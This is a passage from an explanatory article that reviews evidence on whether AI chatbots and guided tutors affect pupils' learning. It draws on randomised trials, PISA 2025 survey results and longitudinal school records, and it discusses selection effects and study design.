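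Kosmyna's team reported that the ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions, and those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided. Their results did not fully return to normal. The researchers called this lasting effect "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Only 18 took part in the last session, so the evidence for any cognitive debt is very weak. The people who switched tools were also writing on topics they had already written about, and nobody repeated a topic with the same tool, so familiarity with the topic could explain some of the change. The study also contradicts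 itself on whether people who went from ChatGPT to writing alone quoted their essays more accurately than those who did the reverse.

The brain recordings are also hard to interpret. The researchers counted connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, so having fewer of them does not necessarily mean a group's brains were less active. Stanković and colleagues add that people who used a search engine were as good at quoting their own essays as people who used no tool, which does not fit the idea that any reliance on a tool builds up cognitive debt.

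The poor quoting is probably real but not very surprising, since people remember their own sentences better than sentences they accepted from a chatbot. It matters to a teacher who sets an essay so that pupils will learn the material. It does not show that anyone became worse at writing or reasoning, because the study did not measure those skills before and after. The study also did not include any children.

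### More accurate chatbots

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a 2026 chatbot rarely gets a school mathematics problem wrong. Bastani and colleagues' estimate of how pupils with plain GPT-4 would do on problems it always solved correctly gives a rough idea of how this might change the result. Practice marks would be 36 points higher than with textbooks, about the same advantage as with the guided tutor, and exam marks would be 3.5 points lower. The interval for the exam runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 2, so accuracy might reduce the harm or make no difference.

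Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that accuracy alone doesn't remove the harm to unaided performance. They gave GPT-5 the correct solutions, and people who used it still did worse when they later worked alone. Accurate answers also make copying harder to spot. A pupil who copied from GPT-4 in 2023 often got the problem wrong, and her teacher could notice from her low practice mark. If she copies from a current model, her homework will be almost perfect.

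Newer models may also explain things better, which would help pupils who read the explanations. It is unclear whether schools can get more pupils to read them. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 trial in secondary schools in which pupils who had to take notes while reading with a chatbot scored 0.13 to 0.14 SD higher than pupils who used only the chatbot. In another trial, written guidance led learners to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores, which suggests that pasting is not the whole problem.

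### From one lesson to years of school

These experiments mainly test the first of the three claims people make when they say a tool stunts children, that a child learns less of the skill the tool performs. The Turkish trial supports that claim for teenagers who practise mathematics with a plain chatbot. Neither that trial nor Liu and colleagues' experiments tested reasoning on unrelated tasks, and almost every test took place within a week of participants using the AI.

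A loss in one lesson does not necessarily grow over time. If a pupil practised every topic for a year with a plain chatbot and lost 5.4 marks each time, as in the Turkish experiment, she would end the year about 5.4 marks behind on the whole course. The gap would widen if later topics depended on earlier ones, because a pupil who never learned to find a slope will get less from a lesson on perpendicular lines. It would narrow if she revised before the real exam or if her teacher noticed and went over the topic again. An experiment that ends after the first test can't show which happens.

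School records cover longer periods. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. They found that exam scores fell within six months of pupils taking up AI, but the full loss on entrance exams took about two years to appear, as one would expect if losses build up. But the pupils chose when to start using AI, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

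The youngest pupils in the Turkish trial were about 14, and most participants in the other experiments were adults, so the results do not show how getting answers from a chatbot affects an eight-year-old who is still learning to read and do arithmetic. Younger children may not yet have used chatbots enough for researchers to measure the effects. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses records of online mathematics work. After ChatGPT appeared, time spent on problems that a chatbot can easily answer fell by 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, but did not fall in Grade 5.

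## AI tutors that give hints and feedback

In the Turkish trial, pupils who practised with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints did about as well in the exam as pupils who used only textbooks. Researchers began building software that guides pupils in this way in the 1970s. These programs, called intelligent tutoring systems, follow a pupil's work step by step, and some American schools have used them for years. Trials of these older systems, mostly with pupils aged about 12 to 15, have run for longer than almost any chatbot trial.

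### How a guided tutor works

A thirteen-year-old solving 3x + 5 = 20 needs to subtract 5 from both sides, then divide both sides by 3. An algebra tutor treats these as separate skills and estimates how likely the student is to know each one.

In 1995, Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University published the classic method for estimating whether a pupil knows a skill. Suppose the program first assumes a 40% chance that a pupil knows how to subtract from both sides of an equation. It also assumes that pupils who know the skill get a step wrong 10% of the time, that those who don't know it guess right 20% of the time, and that each attempt has a 20% chance of teaching the skill to a pupil who lacked it. The chance that she knows the skill and gets the step right is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance that she doesn't know it but guesses right is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If she gets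 the step right, the probability that she knew the skill is therefore 0.36 / 0.48, or 75%. Allowing for what she may have learned from the attempt raises this to 80%, and a second right answer raises it to 96%.

Many tutors treat an estimate of 95% as mastery and stop setting problems on that skill. If her first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen to 26%, and the program would have given her more problems of the same kind.

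The program also checks each step as she works. If she writes 3x = 25, it can detect that she added 5 instead of subtracting it, and point this out before she goes any further. If she is stuck, she can ask for a hint. The program might first ask what she could do to both sides to leave 3x by itself, then remind her that subtraction undoes addition, and finally tell her to write 3x = 15. As she masters each skill, the program moves on to harder equations and prompts her less.

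A chatbot can discuss a mistake in ordinary language, even one that no programmer foresaw. But it does not keep a running estimate of what a pupil knows, or decide what she should practise next, unless someone builds that in. A trial in Taiwan, described in the Stanford University review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this is worth doing. In the trial, 770 high-school pupils took a five-month programming course with the same GPT-4o tutor. For some pupils, software chose each problem based on how they had been working, while the others got the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a certification exam taken without AI.

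### Clicking through to the answer

A pupil who wants to finish quickly can press the hint button until the program displays the answer, then copy it, or she can type 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program accepts a number. Researchers call both tactics "gaming the system". Cognitive Tutor, the best-known program of this kind, treats a request for a hint as a sign that the pupil does not know the step. It then gives her more problems on the same skill, which she can click through in the same way.

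In 2004 Ryan Baker and his colleagues published observations of 70 pupils aged 12 to 14 using a Cognitive Tutor. The pupils spent only about 3% of their time gaming it, but this was more strongly linked to poor learning than any other off-task behaviour, such as chatting. Pupils who often gamed the program scored much lower on a later test than pupils with similar earlier knowledge who never did. Some of the frequent gamers may have disliked mathematics and tried less hard in other ways too.

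Baker's team later wrote software that detected when pupils were gaming the tutor. It gave them extra exercises on the steps they had skipped, while a cartoon dog on the screen looked displeased. Pupils gamed this version less, and those who got many of the extra exercises learned considerably more than pupils who game the tutor heavily usually do.

Pupils can also game a chatbot by claiming they have already tried or by rewording the question. Designers may also struggle to stop the tutor from giving too much away. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) quote an instructor who rewrote his chatbot's instructions several times, "but it kept giving out details". Even if a tutor never gives answers away, a pupil can open an ordinary chatbot in another window.

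### How much help to give

A pupil who gets too little help may waste time, practise a mistake or give up, while one who gets too much does not practise at all. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on Cognitive Tutors, named this the assistance dilemma in 2007. The right amount of help depends partly on what the pupil already knows. A hint that subtraction undoes addition helps a pupil who half remembers the idea, but a beginner may learn more from reading a full solution.

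Walker and colleagues describe a recent trial in which 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Some got the correct answer and an explanation at once, while others first got encouragement, prompts and hints. The students who got the answer at once scored higher on a later test, although the others put in more effort and felt more independent. This seems to conflict with the Turkish trial, in which hints led to better exam marks than plain GPT-4. However, the American students got feedback on their own attempts, while the Turkish pupils could ask for an answer before trying anything.

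It is also unclear when students should get help from AI. In a trial with 105 university students in Spain, students whose chatbot access was controlled by software had better reading scores than those with unrestricted access, but not significantly better scores than those with no chatbot. At an American university, requiring students to attempt a task before using AI made no significant difference to what they learned.

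In the March 2026 edition of the Stanford review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues concluded that tools with teaching guardrails showed more promise than general chatbots. By November the evidence no longer supported this as a general rule. In a study of 241 German pupils in Grades 7 to 9, those who used a chatbot with added prompts about motivation or study strategies learned no more than those who used standard ChatGPT. Walker and colleagues suggest that the kind of content teachers supplied for the Turkish tutor may matter more than the type of tool.

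### Two years of Cognitive Tutor

The largest long trial of a guided tutor tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I in more than 120 American middle and high schools. John Pane of the RAND Corporation led the trial, which randomly assigned half of the schools to switch to the program while the others kept their existing algebra course. Each school took part for two years, with a different group of pupils each year.

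In the first year of the trial, pupils in schools that used Cognitive Tutor and pupils in schools that didn't use it did not differ significantly on a standard algebra test. In the second year, high-school pupils who had used Cognitive Tutor scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher (IES's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary by the US Department of Education's research arm). The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant. A government review, What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), gave the high-school trial its highest rating for design.

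The pupils in the second year did better than those in the first, although each group had used the program for only one year. The most likely explanation is that their teachers had more experience with it. If the trial had stopped after one year, the researchers would have concluded that the program had no effect. We should therefore be cautious about chatbot trials that last a few weeks, whether or not they find a benefit.

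Pupils in both groups were taking a normal algebra course, so extra after-school study does not explain the gain. But the trial tested a whole course, which included new textbooks and four days of teacher training as well as the software. Pupils spend two lessons a week on the software and three on textbook work, according to What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor Algebra I* (2009).

Sales and Pane (2018) found from the software's records that pupils often left a section without mastering it and worked through units out of order, which the designers had not intended. They did this much more in the second year, when the program worked better. Teachers may have learned when to overrule the software, for example to keep a class together. The records cannot show whether skipping helped, because other aspects of teaching may have improved at the same time.

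The gain is much smaller than research on tutoring systems might suggest. In a 2011 review, Kurt VanLehn found that programs that check each step raised scores by about 0.76 SD compared with no tutoring, nearly as much as human tutors (0.79 SD). Most of those studies were small and short, and many used tests that the researchers had written. Raising scores on a standard test after a year-long course in ordinary schools is harder, and the result is a better guide to what a school would gain.

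### Homework with immediate feedback

ASSISTments, a free American program, tells pupils whether each homework answer is right and offers hints on some problems. It also shows teachers which questions the class got wrong. *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (Roschelle, Feng and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial with 2,850 seventh-graders, aged 12 or 13, in 43 schools in Maine. The researchers chose at random which schools would use the program, and teachers had a year to get used to it before the year in which its effect was measured.

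At the end of that year, pupils in the ASSISTments schools scored 0.18 SD higher on a standard mathematics test taken without the program. Pupils with below-average earlier scores gained about 0.29 SD and the others about 0.12 SD. Pupils in the ASSISTments schools had used the program for an average of only 14 hours over the year.

This trial did more than most to keep study time equal. Both groups had laptops, which Maine gives every seventh-grader, and did homework from their usual textbooks under their school's existing policy. But Roschelle and colleagues had not yet analysed whether the two groups did different amounts of homework. The ASSISTments teachers also had five days of training and regular visits from a coach, and learned to spend class time on the problems pupils found hardest. The gain could have come from the feedback to pupils, the reports to teachers or the training. In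 an earlier experiment with 63 pupils, those who got immediate feedback from a computer did better than those who got feedback from their teacher the next day, so immediate feedback probably helped.

A second trial, in North Carolina, followed pupils for longer. *Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied 63 schools, 32 of which used ASSISTments in Grade 7. Because the pandemic closed schools in March 2020 and the state cancelled that year's tests, the researchers used the state mathematics test at the end of Grade 8, a year after the programme had finished. Among 5,991 pupils, those from the ASSISTments schools scored 0.10 SD higher than the others.

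The North Carolina result is unusually good evidence of a lasting gain. It does not show how much the gain faded, because no state test measured it at the end of Grade 7 and the Maine result comes from different pupils. Some pupils may also have kept using ASSISTments in Grade 8, since their teachers were free to use it. To keep homework comparable, the researchers had advised teachers in the other schools who had no homework policy to set at least 20 minutes on three nights a week (IES).

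Arnold Ventures (2024), a foundation that helped fund the North Carolina trial, estimates that the gains equal about 60% of a normal year's progress in mathematics in Maine and 31% in North Carolina. These percentages look large because scores on standard tests rise slowly at this age. Both trials tested only school mathematics, but they show that pupils can get a computer's help with hundreds of homework problems and still do no worse at mathematics when they work without it.

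### LearnLM with a teacher checking every message

In 2025 Google tested LearnLM, an AI model it had trained for teaching, on the British mathematics platform Eedi with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*). Over seven weeks, 91 pupils got a pre-written hint whenever they answered the first question on a topic wrongly. The other 74 got a live chat instead, and the platform chose at random each time whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them.

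Seventeen qualified teachers did the tutoring, and one of them checked each LearnLM message before the pupil saw it. The model had the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind it, along with instructions to ask guiding questions without revealing the answer. The table shows how often pupils then answered correctly, adjusted for their earlier performance.

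| Help after a wrong answer | Second try at the same question | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65% | 56% |
| Human tutor | 91% | 61% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93% | 66% |

Pupils made their second try right after getting help, so it shows little about what they could do unassisted. The first question on the next topic is a better test because pupils answered it before getting any help with it. It measured near transfer, since each topic built on the last. On this question, pupils helped by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those helped by human tutors alone, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

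The trial shows that a teacher who checks AI messages can tutor about as well as one who writes them, but not how well LearnLM would tutor alone. The teachers approved about three-quarters of its 3,617 messages unchanged and found only five factual errors. But nearly half of their edits changed the pace, mostly to avoid exasperating the pupil. One teacher said the model would probe a correct answer further when the child only wanted to go. Without a teacher checking the messages, some of these pupils might have stopped answering.

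Each pupil in the chat group worked with both kinds of tutor. This made the small trial more precise, but it meant the researchers could not measure the effect of using AI for weeks. The pre-written hints are also a weak comparison, because a live chat gives pupils more time on a mistake and the attention of a qualified teacher.

### Extra study time and supervising adults

In 2024 the World Bank ran an after-school programme for first-year senior secondary pupils in Nigeria, most of them about 15 years old. In twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, they practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot running on GPT-4, while teachers supervised them and suggested what to ask. Any after-school programme adds study time, whatever tool it uses. The researchers chose participants at random from the pupils who had signed up.

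In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), Martín De Simone and colleagues reported that pupils offered the programme scored 0.31 SD higher than the comparison group on a pen-and-paper test afterwards. Besides English, the test covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the programme had taught and the comparison group had probably not studied. In English alone, the gain was about 0.23 SD.

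Because pupils were randomly assigned, the programme probably caused the gain, but the trial did not test the chatbot separately from the sessions. The comparison group had no after-school sessions, so it missed 18 hours of English practice with a teacher in the room. A trial that also gave some pupils the same sessions with textbooks would show how much the AI added. The result still matters to a government deciding whether to pay for the programme, because many pupils would otherwise have had no extra lessons.

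Google and Fab AI ran a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,423 pupils in Grades 7 and 8, without adding after-school time. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's guided-learning mode in half of their mathematics lessons. Pupils worked in pairs towards goals their teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class. Walker and colleagues report that these pupils scored 0.26 SD higher than pupils who had standard lessons, and that pupils who were already strong gained more. Because the trial compared two ways of teaching, better-planned lessons could explain part of the gain.

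The cleanest test of what AI adds to existing software is a study by Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues of 6,997 pupils in Grades 6 to 8 at 20 American schools. All the pupils practised mathematics on the same online platform, and some also had an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. According to Walker and colleagues, the tutor slowed the pupils down, so they answered fewer questions, and it did not improve their overall results on a later test. When the platform also made pupils get three answers right in a row before moving on, those with the tutor did better on one question type they had practised, but not on the broader test.

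The two ASSISTments trials compared the program with homework that mostly wasn't marked right away. Pupils on an online practice platform usually find out at once whether they are right, so an AI tutor has less to add, and reading its explanations leaves them less time to solve problems.

Studies of adults have the same problem with study time. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, on questions like those in American graduate school admission tests. Scores rose about 6 percentage points more after an hour with an AI tutor than after watching unrelated videos. The gain was about the same with a human tutor. But nobody spent the hour practising alone, so the study cannot separate the effect of the tutoring from that of an hour's work on the material.

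### The trial at 19 universities

Li and colleagues ran a trial with 7,200 students at 19 universities, nearly all in the United States, between spring 2025 and spring 2026. They asked instructors of statistics, data analysis and similar courses to design their own AI tools, then randomly assigned classes to use them immediately or wait a term. Many instructors built practice tutors or coaches that asked guiding questions, and others built simulations in which students interviewed an AI playing a client or manager.

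On supervised exams without AI, students in the classes that used the tools scored 0.32 SD higher than expected from earlier years' results and the change in the other classes (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The gain was 0.26 SD when the researchers gave each class equal weight.

Extra study does not seem to explain the gain, since records such as attendance, homework completion and time spent online showed no increase. But these records were incomplete and would not show extra practice with the tutor at home. Instructors also knew whether their class had the AI, and the scores came from the courses' own exams, so some instructors with the AI may have taught with more enthusiasm or prepared students more closely for the test. All the instructors had volunteered, and the researchers gave them technical support throughout.

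The tools varied so much that the trial cannot show which of them worked. It does show that a semester with AI can improve university students' unassisted skills, but it is much weaker evidence about children.

### What the Stanford review found

Averages of many studies of AI in education have been unreliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports an audit that found serious flaws in this research. The Stanford researchers instead screened individual papers, and Education Week covered their November results in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026). By the end of June 2026, they had collected 1,686 papers, of which only 52 met their standard for testing cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous edition, 201 were experiments or similar studies, and 32 met the standard.

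AI seemed to help more when students used it to understand new material, practise or get feedback than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Meltzer (2026) summarised the same review more bluntly in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, writing that most AI tools do not help students learn. The review cites nine new studies that found immediate gains when AI supported learning and four that found none. This count ignores the studies' size and quality, and selection may explain part of the difference between the two uses.

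Among the new studies that found lasting gains, the longest follow-up was about a week. Students often enjoyed learning with AI more even when they did not learn more, so a school cannot judge a tutor by pupils' opinions. The collection draws mainly on papers posted before journal publication, and it leaves out the Nigerian trial.

Few of the 52 studies measured reasoning in a broad sense. One exception was a study of 90 Taiwanese tenth-graders. Those who did inquiry activities with ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asks guiding questions, scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than those who got feedback from classmates and those who did no such activities. This is encouraging, but a small study of fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds cannot show how years of AI tutoring would affect a child's reasoning.

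Of the 42 studies in which students themselves used AI, 17 included school pupils, mostly teenagers. None looked only at children below Grade 6 (about age 11 in the US). The youngest pupils were the fifth-graders in the online mathematics records described earlier, which concerned ordinary chatbots rather than guided tutors.

The youngest groups in the studies of guided tutors were sixth-graders who used Coursemojo, a program that asks questions and gives feedback during reading lessons. In two studies of 2,045 and 2,771 pupils, users did better on state reading tests, though in the second study they did no better on another standard test. The researchers did not assign pupils at random, so schools that chose the program may have differed in other ways. None of the 42 studies tested a guided tutor with six- or seven-year-olds, many of whom could not yet read its hints.

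## What surveys and school records show about AI use and test scores

In trials, researchers or teachers decide how pupils use AI. At home pupils decide for themselves, and most evidence on this use comes from surveys and from records that schools and software companies already keep. These sources cover far more pupils than any trial. But pupils who choose to use AI may already differ from those who don't, which can distort comparisons of their test scores, just as comparing GPS users with non-users is misleading if weak navigators are more likely to use GPS.

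### What PISA asked

More than 760,000 pupils aged 15 in 91 countries and economies took PISA in 2025, according to the OECD. They sat the test without a chatbot, so their scores measure unassisted skill. The OECD asked how often they used chatbots for four kinds of schoolwork: summarising a text they had to read, doing preliminary research on a new topic, drafting a writing assignment, and "to help me learn". In OECD countries, 46% used one to help them learn at least once a week. About one in five used AI almost daily, and 14% said they never or almost never used it for any of the four purposes.

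The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, the PISA report chapter that covers AI, shows that the link between AI use and science scores depends on what pupils use AI for. The lower scores mentioned earlier were those of pupils who used chatbots for specific tasks, such as summarising or drafting. Pupils who used a chatbot weekly "to help me learn" scored about the same as those who never did, after allowing for family background. Those who used one for that purpose almost every day scored lower, as did those who used one twice a month or less.

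### The 28-point gap

The gap newspapers reported most widely comes from the question about drafting. According to The Star, pupils who never or almost never drafted with AI scored 509 in science, while those who did so daily or almost daily scored 481. This 28-point gap is between the least and most frequent users on one task. Across the specific tasks, the OECD puts the average gap between non-users and users at around 20 points. The OECD designed the PISA scale to have a standard deviation of about 100 points, so these gaps are roughly 0.28 and 0.2 SD.

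The OECD describes 20 points as "equivalent to being around one year of schooling ahead". This rule of thumb is based on how much pupils typically gain in a year, and Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, uses it to interpret changes in countries' scores. It gives a sense of the gap's size, but it cannot show that users have lost a year of schooling, because the two groups may never have had equal scores. In the same survey, victims of cyberbullying scored 59 points lower in science than other pupils. That converts to about three years of schooling, but it does not show that cyberbullying caused them to lose three years of learning.

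PISA tests each pupil only once, so the OECD has no scores from before the pupils started using chatbots, which it would need to measure a loss. The supposed loss of a full year is also hard to believe. ChatGPT had existed for about two and a half years when most pupils took the test, so a pupil who had used it from the start would have had to learn at only about 60% of the normal speed to lose that much.

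### Harm, selection or different purposes

A 20-point gap could arise even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's score. Suppose half of all pupils read well and average 520 in science, while the other half read poorly and average 460. If a third of the good readers and two-thirds of the poor readers draft their essays with a chatbot, the users will average 480 and the non-users 500. The real difference between the two halves is probably larger than 60 points, so a smaller difference in chatbot use would produce the same gap.

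Family background cannot explain why frequent AI users score lower than pupils who use no AI for schoolwork. Frequent users tend to come from richer homes, and richer pupils usually score higher, so allowing for background would tend to widen the gap. But pupils from equally rich families can have very different marks, and PISA has no record of pupils' marks before they used AI, so frequent users may already have been behind.

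Scores do not fall steadily as chatbot use rises, as they should if chatbots caused the whole gap. For summarising and preliminary research, pupils who used AI between once a month and twice a week outscored both those who used it almost daily and those who used it twice a year or less. Having a chatbot summarise a text twice a year can hardly make anyone worse at science, so the rare users' lower scores must mostly reflect other differences between them and the moderate users. Such differences may also explain the lower scores of some daily users.

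However, pupils who used AI every day or almost every day reported more curiosity than others, whatever they used it for, so they were not simply the least interested pupils. Among AI users, those who used it weekly or daily for specific tasks were also more willing to ask for help than those who used it rarely. Many of them may be keen pupils who find schoolwork hard, which the survey cannot rule out.

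The survey categories also group together pupils who use AI differently. A pupil who never drafts with a chatbot counts as a non-user on the drafting question even if she asks one to explain photosynthesis every evening. "To help me learn" is vaguer, since it could mean getting an explanation or getting the answers. Weekly users in that category had better results, which is consistent with the trials in which explanations and feedback helped, but good pupils may just be more likely to describe their use that way.

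Harm from AI use probably accounts for part of the gap, because pupils in the Turkish trial, who did not choose their tools, learned less with a plain chatbot. PISA cannot show how large that part is. The OECD writes that the pattern may reflect "a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it". Some press reports were less careful. *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) opens by stating that PISA found AI had led to declines in skills and test scores, then quotes the OECD's warning against reading the results that way.

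Comparing countries does not help much either. Among systems that score above average, pupils in Japan and Estonia use AI for schoolwork relatively little, while Singapore has a large national policy that includes AI tools. Use varied less among systems that score below average. The OECD suggests that some of these systems may have adopted AI faster to make up for weak results, in which case low scores would again be a cause of AI use.

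### Phones and laptops in the same survey

PISA's results on phone bans show how misleading such comparisons can be. On average, pupils in schools that ban mobile phones scored 4 points lower in science than pupils with similar backgrounds in schools that do not. The bans did not necessarily cause this gap. The OECD suggests that systems with weak results may have been more likely to ban phones, and it found no link between the spread of bans since 2022 and changes in countries' science or reading scores.

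Phone bans may still reduce distraction in class, their most direct aim. About 27% of pupils in schools with a ban said that devices distracted their classmates in most or all science lessons, compared with 32% in schools with neither a ban nor guidelines for using devices in particular subjects. Nearly half of pupils in OECD countries now attend a school that bans phones, up from 34% in 2022.

As with AI, pupils who used devices moderately did best. Those who spent up to five hours a day learning on devices at school scored higher than those who spent no time or more than five hours. For leisure use at school, scores were highest among pupils who spent up to an hour a day and fell as the time increased. Playing games for hours during the school day could easily harm learning, but pupils who have already lost track of a lesson may also be more likely to pick up a phone.

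### Lessons in checking what AI produces

About six in ten pupils said their teachers had asked them in class to judge the quality of AI-generated information. Among these pupils, those who used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher in science than those who used it occasionally or not at all. A school could take this as a reason to teach pupils to check AI's answers and then let them use it.

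The OECD favours teaching pupils to judge AI output, but warns that its data cannot show what caused the higher scores, since better-off pupils were more likely to have had these lessons. According to a note to the analysis, pupils who had practised judging AI output no longer scored higher on average once the OECD allowed for the backgrounds of pupils and schools. Those who had practised judging online information in general still did. PISA therefore provides little evidence that lessons in judging AI output raise science scores, though they may still be worth having, since a pupil who can spot a wrong answer is less likely to learn it.

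### Scores were already falling

Average PISA scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading, 22 in maths and 7 in science between 2015 and 2025. About half of the fall in reading and more than half of the fall in maths had happened by the previous round in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot have started the decline.

Chatbots could have worsened the decline in reading scores, which fell by about 14 points between 2015 and 2022 and by another 14 in the next three years. Schleicher lists likely causes unrelated to chatbots, including screen time replacing longer reading, fewer young people reading for pleasure, and changed attitudes to school since the pandemic, which may be reflected in more absence. The share of pupils who read quickly but inaccurately nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%, but comparing those two years doesn't show how much of the rise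 came after ChatGPT.

If using chatbots for specific tasks caused the whole 20-point gap in science scores, and half of pupils used them that way, the OECD average in science would have fallen by 10 points, other things being equal. It actually fell by 3 points. Recovery from the pandemic could have offset part of a larger loss, and trends differed widely between countries. Science scores rose by 12 points in the United Kingdom and fell by 25 in Latvia, although pupils in both countries can use chatbots.

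In Canada the decline goes back two decades. The Peak's *The kids are not alright* reports that more than a quarter of pupils scored below PISA's baseline for maths in 2025, up from 10.1% in 2003, and that the share below the reading baseline rose from 9.5% to nearly 22%. In October 2026 MobileSyrup's *AI chatbots hurt Canadian teens' education, says McGill prof* described a new study as showing that growing reliance on AI is causing teenagers to score worse on tests. In November Adam Dubé, who researches learning at McGill University, argued in Tolerance.ca's *Les chatbots basés sur l'IA nuisent à l'apprentissage des adolescents* that daily AI use sets teenagers back and that governments should regulate it quickly.

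To show that AI use lowers teenagers' test scores, researchers would need to know how each teenager was doing before starting to use AI, and to compare those who started with similar teenagers who did not. Lower scores among daily users would not be enough, since PISA found the same pattern and could not explain it. Comparing Canadian scores before and after 2022 would not be enough either, because the scores began falling much earlier.

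### Following the same pupils in China

The study of Chinese secondary pupils described earlier had records of the same pupils over time, so the researchers could compare how pupils' marks changed after they took up AI with how non-users' marks changed over the same months. This comparison controls for differences between pupils that stay constant, such as parents' education or general ability, and PISA data cannot be used to do the same.

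Among pupils who took up AI, homework marks rose by 18% and time spent on homework fell by about a third, but marks in closed-book exams fell by 20%, according to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20 of their exam scores* (2026). Scores on high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%. Glass and Kang found the same split between homework and exams among American university students before chatbots existed.

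Strömberg and colleagues found the losses mainly among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished homework exceptionally fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that AI was doing the work. Users who spent about as long on homework as non-users lost little. Pupils may not notice the problem. The researchers think AI can give them a misleading feeling of fluency by making tasks seem effortless, Zhang (2026) reports in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*.

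These results are stronger evidence of harm than PISA's, but a pupil's circumstances can change just as they start using AI. Someone who loses interest in school, or whose parents separate, may start copying homework and do worse in exams for the same reason. Their marks would then have fallen even without AI, though perhaps by less. The comparison between pupils who did their homework quickly and slowly has a similar weakness, because those who kept spending time on it may be more conscientious.

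Two findings suggest that selection does not explain the whole loss. High-achieving pupils had especially large losses, although they were the least likely to have turned to AI because they were struggling. The full loss also took about two years to appear, whereas a sudden crisis at home would probably have lowered marks sooner.

A 20% fall is still surprisingly large. It would lower a score of 70 to 56. If marks had a standard deviation of 15, that would be a loss of more than 0.9 SD, several times the loss in the Turkish trial. Two years of copying might do more damage than four lessons with a chatbot, but some of the difference is probably due to selection.

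### Word problems and graphs

Another way to deal with selection is to compare different kinds of problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* does this with records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million users a year, from fifth grade to university. Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, worked on it with researchers at the publisher McGraw Hill. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, their method relies on early chatbots having been much more useful for some problems than for others.

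Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and get the answer at once, but for a graphing problem they have to upload a screenshot and then redraw the graph with the platform's own tools. If students were getting worse at mathematics in general, because of the pandemic or distraction, both kinds of problem should have been affected. If they were copying from chatbots, the change should have been mainly in word problems.

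From early 2023, students spent less and less time on word problems but about as long as before on graphs. By late 2025, university students' time on word problems had fallen by 27%, from about four minutes to less than three, and high-school students' by 31%. The researchers think some students lowered the average by spending only a few seconds on each problem. Students also rushed the word problems in unsupervised college placement tests, but in supervised ones they took as long as students had before ChatGPT.

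Many universities let new students practise on ALEKS and retake the placement test to get into a higher course. After ChatGPT appeared, students got more word problems right in unsupervised practice but fewer right in the supervised test afterwards. Their results on graph problems did not fall.

The size of the fall on word problems is unclear. FutureEd says that the share of correct answers in supervised tests dropped from about 80% to about 60%, and calls this a reduction of roughly 25% in the odds of a correct answer. The two descriptions do not match, because odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A share of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and cutting those by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75% correct. The loss could therefore be as small as 5 percentage points or as large as 20.

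The comparison rules out any cause that affects word problems and graphs equally, but not one that affects word problems more. For example, weaker readers would lose more marks on word problems because they require more reading. But poor reading would not explain why students suddenly did better and worked faster when nobody was watching, while chatbot use would explain both. The researchers could not see what else students had open on their screens, so they cannot say which students used AI or how much each of them lost.

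The evidence of lost learning comes from university placement tests, so it covers only people of about 18 or older. The records show only that school pupils spent less time on problems a chatbot can solve. That is a warning sign, but pupils may have spent some of that time stuck.

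## How to test whether AI tutors harm development

Surveys and school records cannot show whether AI stunts children's reasoning, because pupils choose how to use it. Most trials end too soon to show this either. A better trial would randomly assign classes to different tools, keep practice time equal, and test pupils repeatedly without AI over two years. No one appears to have run such a trial. Walker and colleagues ask researchers to do more work in schools, to test students after taking the AI away, and to check whether effects last and carry over to other tasks.

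### Four groups of classes

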